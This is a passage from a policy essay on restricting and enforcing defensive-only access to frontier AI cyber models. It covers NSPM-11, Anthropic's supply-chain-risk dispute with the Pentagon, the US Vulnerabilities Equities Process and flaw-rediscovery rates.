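- **Deny by Default** applies to the highest-risk abilities, which only selected defenders get.

IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes the highest-risk abilities as those at the level of a nation-state. Access depends on how dangerous an ability is and what the user would do with it. For example, a developer might let anyone use a model to sort security alerts, let vetted firms use it to reverse-engineer malware, and let only a few partners use it to build exploits autonomously. An intelligence agency would therefore not automatically get access to every ability, and a small software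 company might qualify for a powerful one.

The framework proposed small coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which later became partners in Project Glasswing. But Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), who helped to coin the term "differential access", argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that restricting a model only gives defenders more time. Somebody still has to decide which defenders need help first, turn the model into a tool that a water utility can run, and send engineers to install it. Ee and Kraprayoon give the example of UPGRADE, a US government programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated tools to find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. One of its teams is building simulated hospitals to test the tools.

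OpenAI's trusted access programme, now part of Daybreak, is the larger of the two main schemes. It had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September. CyberScoop reported that the programme had three levels in May. Ordinary GPT-5.5 was available for general work. Security professionals could apply for a version with fewer obstacles to tasks such as analysing malware and checking patches. The most capable version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for specialised work under controlled conditions.

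The vetting rules are less clear than the access levels. OpenAI says that "verified defenders" can get more permissive tools if they accept "stronger verification, scope controls, and oversight", and that security testing requires permission. Its Daybreak page does not list what an applicant has to prove, so an outsider cannot tell how hard it would be for a criminal with a convincing company website to get access.

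OpenAI also reaches defenders indirectly, by supplying its models to security firms that build them into products their customers already use (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). OpenAI says these partners had announced more than 35 products and services by September.

Anthropic began with far fewer users, but it also has a Cyber Verification Program, which makes its models refuse fewer requests for authorised work such as taking malware apart or judging whether a flaw can be exploited. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by the technology services company WWT, advises organisations to apply to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes.

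Limiting access does not make a model safe from theft. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that a model reserved for a few defenders is a valuable target, and that its security depends on every partner and contractor with access to it. This is also a reason not to add users without good cause. If each account has a chance p of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that attackers get at least one of n accounts is:

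1 − (1 − p)^n

If each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen, independent of the others, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 10% for 100 accounts and almost 100% for 10,000. Real thefts are not independent, monitoring can limit what a thief does, and a classified network is much harder to reach from outside. But a less restricted model does more damage in the wrong hands than an ordinary one, so it makes sense to give it to fewer people.

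### What NSPM-11 asks for

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". One stated purpose is rapid experimentation "across potential applications". Staff therefore get the models first and then look for uses, whereas under narrow access someone names a task before granting the access it needs.

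The memorandum covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national-security systems or has a national-security role. Its long list of addressees leaves out the health secretary, whose department includes the CDC, which runs the national wastewater network. Broad deployment on these terms would therefore do little directly for the CDC.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed three days earlier, is closer to narrow access. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes that the order lets the NSA decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials who review those models before release get early access for only one stated purpose.

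NSPM-11 bars any company from having the capability to "prevent use of" an AI system on which US personnel depend for their missions, or to disable, degrade or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It does not contain the phrase "any lawful use", the demand at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The clause restricting companies does not require an agency to use a model for every purpose, so the NSA could buy one solely to test classified systems and write that limit into its own orders.

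Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with any company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. A single disagreement would not seem to meet that test, but the memorandum does not specify how many would.

The same clause lets agencies make exceptions for up to a year when a relationship is necessary for national security. The White House lists testing arrangements, the sharing of threat intelligence, urgent operational needs and "other mission-critical applications" as possible grounds. The head of the agency must report each exception in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. So the memorandum allows an agency to take a company's help with particular defensive tasks while rejecting its terms for everything else.

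These exceptions are an unreliable basis for defensive work. Scanning software for flaws is not explicitly listed, so an agency would have to treat it as testing or as mission-critical. The memorandum does not specify whether an agency can renew an exception, so a team that spends months building its tools around one model could lose access to that model at the end of the year.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

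Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises an appeals court's opinion, describes what followed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. On 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

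None of the nine tasks in the table requires either of the prohibited uses. Attribution comes closest, because intercepted messages can include those of Americans, but tracking a group of foreign hackers is much narrower than mass surveillance. The two sides could in principle have continued all nine tasks while they argued about weapons and surveillance.

Government agencies still had some access to Anthropic's Mythos after the removal order. The NSA, part of the Pentagon, was testing Mythos Preview in April, a month after the order. In June Breaking Defense called the NSA's use of Mythos an exception to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, and noted that NSPM-11 allows a waiver for it. CPO Magazine's *New White House AI Platform to Foster Public-Private Coordination on Security Vulnerabilities* cited reports in July that both the NSA and CISA were using Mythos while Anthropic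 remained on a federal blacklist.

According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Judge Lin, a federal judge in California, noted the same contradiction. The Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin found inconsistent with a "genuine fear" that the company was a saboteur. Agencies also began new defensive work without settling the argument over weapons, which suggests that defensive uses can be separated from the disputed ones. However, the reports do not give the terms on which the NSA got Mythos, and an agency that also spies could have used it for more than defence.

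The dispute may also have contributed to CISA's nine-week wait for Mythos, which nobody has publicly explained. CISA belongs to a different department, but a quarrel at that level may have made officials elsewhere cautious. The delay did not necessarily do much harm, because CISA could have started with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos on cyber benchmarks within weeks, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt.

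Military contractors probably felt a more direct effect. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the designation still applied to the "Defense Industrial Base", the companies that supply the military (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). A contractor that had been using Claude to check code for the Pentagon's systems would presumably have had to find another tool, so a disagreement about autonomous weapons could interrupt the repair of ordinary software.

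The appeals court in Washington took a different view. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than spend time and money examining every possible use of Claude by each main contractor. That burden is a fair objection to deciding access task by task. But the Pentagon was removing a product already in many systems, and listing the permitted systems for one new testing team is a much smaller job.

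The courts also considered whether Anthropic could disable a model after delivering it. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". According to the law firm Jones Walker, Judge Lin found that the company "has no ability to access, alter, or shut down the deployed model" inside secure government systems. The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber". Cyber defenders also need new versions, because a model that nobody updates will soon find fewer flaws than the models attackers have. They therefore depend on their supplier even if it cannot access the installed copy. Having several suppliers reduces that dependence, whatever purposes the contracts allow.

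In December 2026 Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk. It had received two designations under separate laws. Judge Lin set one aside on 27 August, but on 25 September the appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers any company that can manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the company's motives. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deceit, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

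On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

A court victory for Anthropic might change little in practice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September and expected to move the rest that month. MeriTalk notes that even Judge Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

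### Do staff need broad access to learn?

People learn what a model can and cannot do by using it every day. An analyst who has only taken a course may not notice when a model treats an empty search result as proof that nothing is wrong. Broad use could also reveal defensive applications that nobody had planned. NSPM-11 orders a training curriculum for national-security staff and a reserve of outside AI experts. It also directs agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to officials.

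This is a good argument for giving many officials an ordinary model, but a weak one for giving them a less restricted model or for insisting on any lawful use. An official who uses an ordinary model to summarise reports will learn how it makes mistakes, and can get a more capable version after moving to a team that needs one. Agencies can look for new uses through short trials with a few volunteers, and extend the ones that work.

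Cost is another reason to match the model to the task. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A budget that pays for a smaller model to scan 1,000 programs would pay for Mythos to scan only about 40. Unless the extra flaws Mythos finds are much more dangerous, a defender would often do better to scan everything with the cheaper model and keep Mythos for the most important systems.

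The shortage of skill is also most serious outside the national-security agencies. Ee and Kraprayoon describe hospitals, utilities and port authorities that cannot compete with banks for security staff and need time to learn how to supervise a new tool. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* argues that banks, hospitals and utilities stay exposed while they wait for the best tools. This supports giving access to more defenders, most of whom work outside the military and intelligence agencies. A programme with thousands of users is still narrow in the sense that matters here if they may use the model only for defence.

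### Do shared computers and secret data require it?

Running a frontier model on a classified network is expensive because the government needs secure data centres and security-cleared staff to run them. Suppose an installation costs $100 million a year. Each defensive team using it would have to justify $50 million if there were two teams, but only $2 million if there were 50. NSPM-11 calls for a plan for secure computing centres and for exchanges through which agencies can share models and data.

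But teams can share computers without sharing permissions. One installation could let the NSA's testers build exploits for a list of the government's own systems, while letting analysts in another building only search and summarise. OpenAI already offers different levels of access to different customers. The argument is stronger when applied to budgets. If Congress would pay for the installation only because military planners also wanted it, the defensive teams would depend on the broader programme for funding, even though they had no technical need for it.

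The need to work with secret data is a sound reason to put a model on a classified network, but not to let everyone on the network use it for every purpose. Intelligence agencies already restrict secret files to the people who need them, and could restrict a powerful model in the same way. The developer usually cannot see what happens on such a network, so the agency would have to enforce those limits itself.

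### Does stopping attackers at the source require it?

Much industrial equipment will stay unpatched for years. A government could protect some of it by breaking into attackers' servers and shutting them down, which requires no action from the water company or the hospital. No other task in the table could help so many defenders who are slow to patch at once. This task also needs the most dangerous kind of access, because the people doing it have to build working exploits and use them on other people's computers.

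The public evidence that AI improves defence comes from scanning code, writing patches, investigating alerts and checking genetic sequences, not from operations against attackers' networks. CISA's results with government code, for example, don't show how well Cyber Command would do abroad. Any protection from operations against attackers' networks may also be brief, because attackers can rent new servers. A government may still have good reasons to use AI for these operations, but it should justify them by their own results and approve each one separately.

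### Should a government accept a company's limits?

The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic was partly about reliability. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation. Media reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that it raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove a government but have no say over who runs an AI company.

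Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern who sets the limits and do not show that the limits should be wide. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of NSPM-11 by two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the memorandum forbids unlawful domestic surveillance but leaves open who decides what is unlawful, and would give that authority to Congress. Congress could also pass a law letting an agency use a certain model only for defence, and no company would then need a veto.

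Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, doubts whether people will trust this administration to follow its own rules on accountability. The privacy group EPIC writes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. If they are right, a company's contractual limits may be one of the few checks available until Congress acts. Horowitz also asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

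The danger of losing a supplier depends on the task. A commander mid-operation cannot wait for a replacement model, but if a developer withdrew a model that CISA was using to scan code, the agency could switch to a competitor's and lose days or weeks. The demand that no company be able to disable a system is therefore much easier to justify for weapons than for software repair.

Allied governments could lose access to American models through a decision by the US government as well as by the developer. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and Indian developers lost access overnight, Constantin reports. A contract allowing any lawful use would not have helped them, because the order came from a government, not the company. Britain has announced a national defence system called Cyber Shield, which is meant to use AI agents to test and protect its defences, with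 a focus on critical infrastructure. The plan had no budget or timetable in July, according to CPO Magazine. A country in Britain's position would gain more security from a second supplier, or from an open-weight model that it can run itself, than from permission to use one American model for more purposes.

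## Will access granted for defence stay defensive?

An agency that uses a frontier model only to check its own systems will still find flaws in software that other people use. If it finds one in Windows, it can tell Microsoft, which will patch the flaw for everyone, including foreign spies. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into the spies' computers, which leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it. There is little public evidence of which option agencies choose when a model finds the flaw, and the latest US count of flaws reported for repair covers 2023. The NSA reportedly uses Claude Mythos both to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in foreign ones.

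### How the United States decides

Since 2010 the US government has had a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* sets out the steps:

1. An agency that discovers a zero-day describes it to the VEP's secretariat and recommends reporting it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
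3. They have five days to say whether either choice would affect their own offensive or defensive work.
4. If the agencies cannot agree, the review board votes.
5. If the board decides to report the flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to do so. If the board decides to keep it, members look at it again every year, or within one business day if they learn that criminals or a foreign government are exploiting it.

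The board can also choose something in between, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board under its current 2017 charter. They include Homeland Security, State, the Treasury, Commerce, the CIA and the Pentagon. The NSA takes part under the Pentagon and runs the secretariat. No member represents the companies or the public that use the software.

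The charter gives the board four sets of considerations. The first is defensive: how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether users would install a patch. The others are the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations, the effect on relations with industry, and the effect on relations with other countries. The charter favours reporting the flaw unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, points out that even Microsoft struggles to judge how dangerous a flaw is, because other companies build Microsoft's code into medical devices and bank machines without telling it.

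The board never votes on some flaws. An agency that buys a flaw under a non-disclosure agreement, or gets one from a foreign government under a similar understanding, only has to tell the board's chair. The charter also lets agencies skip the vote for flaws they find in security research or incident response and intend to report quickly, a sensible exemption for a team like CISA's.

All of this is policy, and a president can change it without Congress. A critic quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) said this could happen "with the stroke of a pen". Agencies have ignored the process before. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed the software flaws it held, and only internally.

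### What do the published counts show?

The US government reported 39 flaws to developers or the public in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new that year. Agencies had kept the other ten secret for at least a year before the board changed its mind. The intelligence agencies do not track how many of the 39 have been patched.

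The appendix doesn't give the number of flaws the board decided to keep. Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that rate held for the new flaws, the board kept at most about three in addition to the 29 it disclosed. But this estimate excludes the exempt flaws, and the ten reversals suggest that the board had built up a larger stock of kept flaws over earlier years. The law has required an appendix like this every year since 2018, but the one for 2023 appears to be the only one the government has released.

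The process was also small before models could search code on their own, as the yearly total of 39 flaws shows. Anthropic reported about 130 times as many flaws to open-source projects in 2026. If an agency's model confirmed 1,000 new flaws in a year, the board would have to consider around 20 every week. It could delegate the easy cases, or let agencies report everything by default and discuss only the exceptions. An overloaded board could also approve whatever the finder recommends, which would let the NSA decide what happens to the flaws it finds.

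The charter applies to any newly discovered flaw that is not yet public, so in principle it covers flaws found by AI models. The government does not appear to have said whether agencies submit them in practice. A confidentiality clause in a contract with an AI developer might bring some findings under the exemption for non-disclosure agreements. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the process must change because of the coming surge in flaws found by AI, and the security company Rapid7 has also called for an update.

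Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for vulnerability reports, does not seem to have changed the process, but it does bring the NSA closer to flaws that companies find. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the NSA's director among the officials who make up the clearinghouse. The NSA could not stop a repair by keeping such a flaw quiet, because the finder can always tell the developer directly. But it might be able to use the flaw in the weeks before a patch exists, and the government has not publicly ruled this out.

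### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file-sharing software. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had NSA hacking tools and published some of them. *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (Dark Reading, 2017) links that leak to demands for more openness about the flaws such tools exploit. After the leak, the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which published a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue itself on 14 April.

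On 12 May, a program called WannaCry began encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It used EternalBlue to spread from machine to machine without anyone clicking on anything. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of England's NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other health services. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

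The NSA did not intend any of this, and it may have collected valuable intelligence in those five years. But it could keep the flaw secret only until someone stole it. Much of the rest of the damage was due to slow patching, since owners had almost two months beforehand to install the patch. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, they would have had about five years, and many would have replaced their machines by then anyway.

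The NSA has also reported serious flaws when no theft had forced it to. In January 2020 it announced that it had told Microsoft about a critical flaw in Windows 10. *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains* (Loomis and Scott, 2021) explains that attackers could have used the flaw to read encrypted web traffic and pass off malware as genuine Microsoft code.

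### How often do two parties find the same flaw?

Keeping a software flaw secret does the public little harm if nobody else finds it or steals it. In 2017, RAND studied how often others find such flaws, using more than 200 exploits from a private seller. The flaws typically lasted about seven years before someone disclosed them or a new version of the software removed them. RAND estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of such a stockpile each year.

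Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the figure much higher in the same year. They checked more than 4,000 flaws, mostly in browsers and Android phones, for duplicate reports and estimated that somebody found 15–20% of them again within a year.

The two estimates measure different things. RAND compared one private collection with flaws that had become public, so it could not count any that another government had also found and kept secret. Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many researchers search with similar tools, and many of the bugs they counted would have been useless to a spy. A rival state could find the NSA's secret flaws at a higher or lower rate than either estimate.

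Small differences in the yearly chance that others find a flaw matter when an agency keeps it for years. If that chance is r every year, the chance that someone has found the flaw after n years is 1 − (1 − r)^n. The last row of the table is illustrative.

| Chance of discovery each year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 6% | 11% | 25% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 15% | 28% | 56% |
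| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 20% | 36% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97% |

Reporting a flaw has its own danger, because attackers can learn from the patch. Let p be the chance that an attacker finds or steals the secret flaw, and q the share of systems that install the patch before attacks begin. Suppose attackers would hit every system they could. Keeping the flaw secret then exposes an average share p of systems, and reporting it exposes 1 − q. Reporting is safer for the public when

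p > 1 − q

For a browser that updates itself, q might be 95%, so reporting is safer if p is above 5%. Even at RAND's rate, p passes that level within a year. For factory controllers, q might be only 30%, so p would have to exceed 70%. That takes more than five years at a discovery rate of 20% a year, and less than two at 50%. A Lawfare commentary similarly argues that if a government discloses a flaw and nobody deploys a patch, it loses a source of intelligence and gains no security.

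The formula overstates the risk of reporting flaws, because attackers seem to ignore most published ones, as VulnCheck's count of flaws reported by Anthropic suggests. Even so, secrecy does the most harm when software is widely used, easy to update and likely to attract others looking for flaws.

### Does AI make secrets harder to keep?

Frontier AI probably increases the rate at which others discover software flaws that spy agencies keep secret, though nobody appears to have measured the new rate. In April 2026 alone, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. If a spy agency was keeping a SharePoint flaw secret that spring, Microsoft's engineers were much more likely than before to find and fix it.

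Models have also uncovered flaws that had survived for two decades or more in Firefox and OpenBSD. In RAND's data, a flaw's long survival was a fair sign that other people were not close to finding it. That sign is much weaker now because anyone with a capable model can search old code again. Some discoveries have directly overlapped too, including 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that someone else had patched first.

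However, eighteen is a small number compared with Anthropic's thousands of reports, and it includes only overlaps that ended in a public fix. Some overlaps may also occur because a model remembered a flaw from its training data instead of discovering it. Resilient Cyber relays a finding by Rival Security that one of the celebrated flaws credited to Mythos was already in the public catalogue and in the model's training data. A proper test would give two developers' models the same unfamiliar code and count the flaws that both found. The government could help by publishing the number of flaws it kept secret that others later discovered. Zero Day notes that such information about the ten reversals in 2023 would have been useful.

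A higher rate of rediscovery strengthens the case for reporting flaws, but agencies may not report more of them. At first, an agency can give up a flaw more easily because a model can find another. But *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how good exploits could later become scarce if companies repair most of the flaws that models find. An agency with only a few working exploits left would have a stronger motive to keep each one secret.

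### The NSA's two jobs

General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, is also the national manager responsible for protecting the government's national-security systems. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), he promised "a strategic balance" between the roles.

Combining offence and defence at the NSA has advantages. People who break into systems know what defenders miss, and Healey and Daniel write that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some of the most dangerous flaws. But it also makes it hard to give the NSA a model for defence only, because an analyst's search for flaws in Windows can serve either purpose, and nobody has to decide which until the search is over.

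"We want access to all the models," said Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The article also cites New York Times reporting, based on current and former officials, that the NSA was experimenting with Mythos, testing its ability to identify weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran and using it to test the defences of US military networks. The only defensive reason to look for weaknesses in an adversary's network is to use what is learned against that adversary's hackers, although finding a weakness is not the same as exploiting it.

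The Financial Times reported in June that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to help it use Mythos. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed whether the agency uses the model in offensive missions. Defense One (2026) reported in May that Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools.

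US policy in general is moving towards more offence. In May the administration listed offensive cyber operations as a counterterrorism tool, Resilient Cyber reports. In August a presidential memorandum offered companies that join a new cyber programme some protection from federal prosecution, according to a law firm's reading in *Policy Pulse* (2026). The firm adds that the memorandum does not mention vulnerability disclosure. Healey told Zero Day that it was easy to imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep a flaw secret unless they had a reason to report it.

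### What could enforce a limit to defence?

A developer or a legislature could combine several measures. Each catches something different, and most become weaker on a classified network.

| Measure | What it can catch or prevent | What goes wrong on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Nothing by themselves, but they define a breach | The developer cannot see a breach |
| Vetted users | Strangers and staff with no defensive job | A vetted analyst may also work on offence |
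| Restricted tools and data | Scans of unlisted systems, attempts to build exploits | The agency controls the lists and can change them |
| Logs | What users asked and what the model found | The agency holds the logs |
| Outside audit | Missing logs and flaws that nobody reported | Auditors need clearance and complete records |
| A civilian agency | Direct use by spies and military hackers | It may have no authority over classified systems |

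Contract terms work best when the developer runs the model on its own servers, where it can watch for forbidden requests and cut off a user. If the agency runs the model on its own classified network, the developer normally sees nothing. Defense One points out that the NSA's "access" could mean either arrangement, or only a joint security test, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic can observe. Company engineers working on site would see more than the company can through its servers, but secrecy rules may stop them from telling their employer.

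NSPM-11 also bars companies from disabling, without approval, a model that missions depend on. A developer could still sue or refuse to supply the next version, but either would take months, and the company would first have to learn about the breach. Cutting off access would also be a crude remedy. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute in June, and a cut-off like that takes the model away from the team that protects military networks as well as from any team that attacks foreign ones.

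Restricting a model's tools and data is more promising when the code it checks is used only by the agency. If a model can reach only the source code of an agency's own payroll system, an analyst can do little with it except find flaws in that system. But if the system runs on Windows or uses a common open-source library, a flaw in that shared code can also be used to break into foreign computers. No filter on requests can prevent this, because the request to find the flaw is the same whether the analyst plans to fix it or exploit it.

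Controlling what happens to the findings would be easier. The software around the model could record a cryptographic fingerprint of every confirmed flaw, as Anthropic does in its public ledger. The agency would have to report each flaw to the software's developer within a fixed time unless the VEP board voted to keep it secret. An auditor could then check the records against the reports developers received and the board's votes, and ask about any flaw that appears in neither. An analyst could still get around this by finding the same flaw again with an open-weight model that keeps no records, but that takes deliberate effort and would be hard to do on a large scale without colleagues noticing.

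Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees have the clearances needed for auditing, but an aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that even the classified VEP reports did not provide enough information for proper oversight. The public could not learn from them, for example, how often offensive agencies outvoted defensive ones. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) found that the process had too little accountability and public trust. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, lists proposals to put private-sector representatives on the board and shorten the time that agencies can keep a flaw secret. Private-sector members might notice that a flaw affects hospitals, but companies would worry about a competitor on the board learning of unpatched flaws in their products.

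Putting the model in a civilian agency such as CISA separates it from people whose job is to attack. CISA does not spy on other countries, so it has less reason to keep a flaw secret. But it can pass findings to the NSA, and spies can gain access to the model through a civilian body. Axios reported that Britain's counterparts to the NSA said they had access to Mythos through the country's AI Security Institute. Civilian agencies are also not always more open. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) concerns reports that officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

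Together, these measures could work well for civilian government code, where CISA would use the model on the developer's servers and every finding would be recorded. For classified systems, the public would have to rely on the agency's own records and on auditors whose reports are not public.

### Theft of the access or the findings

Rules on what an agency may do with a model do not stop someone who steals access to its account. According to Resilient Cyber, Bloomberg reported in April that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos through an outside contractor, only weeks after Anthropic restricted the model to selected organisations. Logs can reveal this kind of theft if somebody monitors them for unusual hours, locations or requests. A closed network would be much harder for an outsider to enter, but a dishonest employee already has access, and the developer cannot help detect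 one.

The results of a defensive search may be even more attractive to attackers than the model itself, because a list of confirmed, unpatched flaws saves them the work of finding them. An agency that finds flaws faster than it repairs them builds up a collection much like the one the NSA lost, even if it never means to attack anyone. It can limit the danger by scanning only as much code as it can repair, sending findings to developers promptly and deleting working exploits once a patch exists. It cannot take these precautions with a flaw it has decided to keep secret.

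### Can offensive work also protect people?

The White House defended the VEP in 2017 by arguing that the government had to keep some capability against "extremely capable actors" whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered. An agency that has broken into a foreign hacking group's network might learn which hospital the group will attack next, or discover that the group is using a zero-day in an American product. A purely defensive team might never have seen that zero-day, and reporting it could protect millions of people.

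Police operations provide some public evidence that acting against an attacker's tools can help. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had, with a court's permission, removed Chinese state hackers' malware from hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices, without the owners having to do anything. The hackers had used the routers to hide attacks on essential services. But the protection was temporary, because restarting a router could undo it. The case also does not show that the government needed a secret flaw or a frontier model.

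To justify keeping a software flaw secret on protective grounds, an agency should be able to show which attacks it discovered or stopped by exploiting the flaw, and how soon it warned the targets. It should also show that a stolen password or an already public flaw would not have worked. After an operation shuts down a group's servers, investigators could measure how long the group stays inactive, compared with similar groups that nobody disrupted. Measuring what frontier AI adds would require a separate comparison, in which analysts attempt similar operations with and without the model.

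Agencies could give most of this evidence to cleared auditors without revealing their sources, and publish totals after a delay. The totals should include the harm to the public, measured by how many flaws other people found and exploited while the agency kept them secret.
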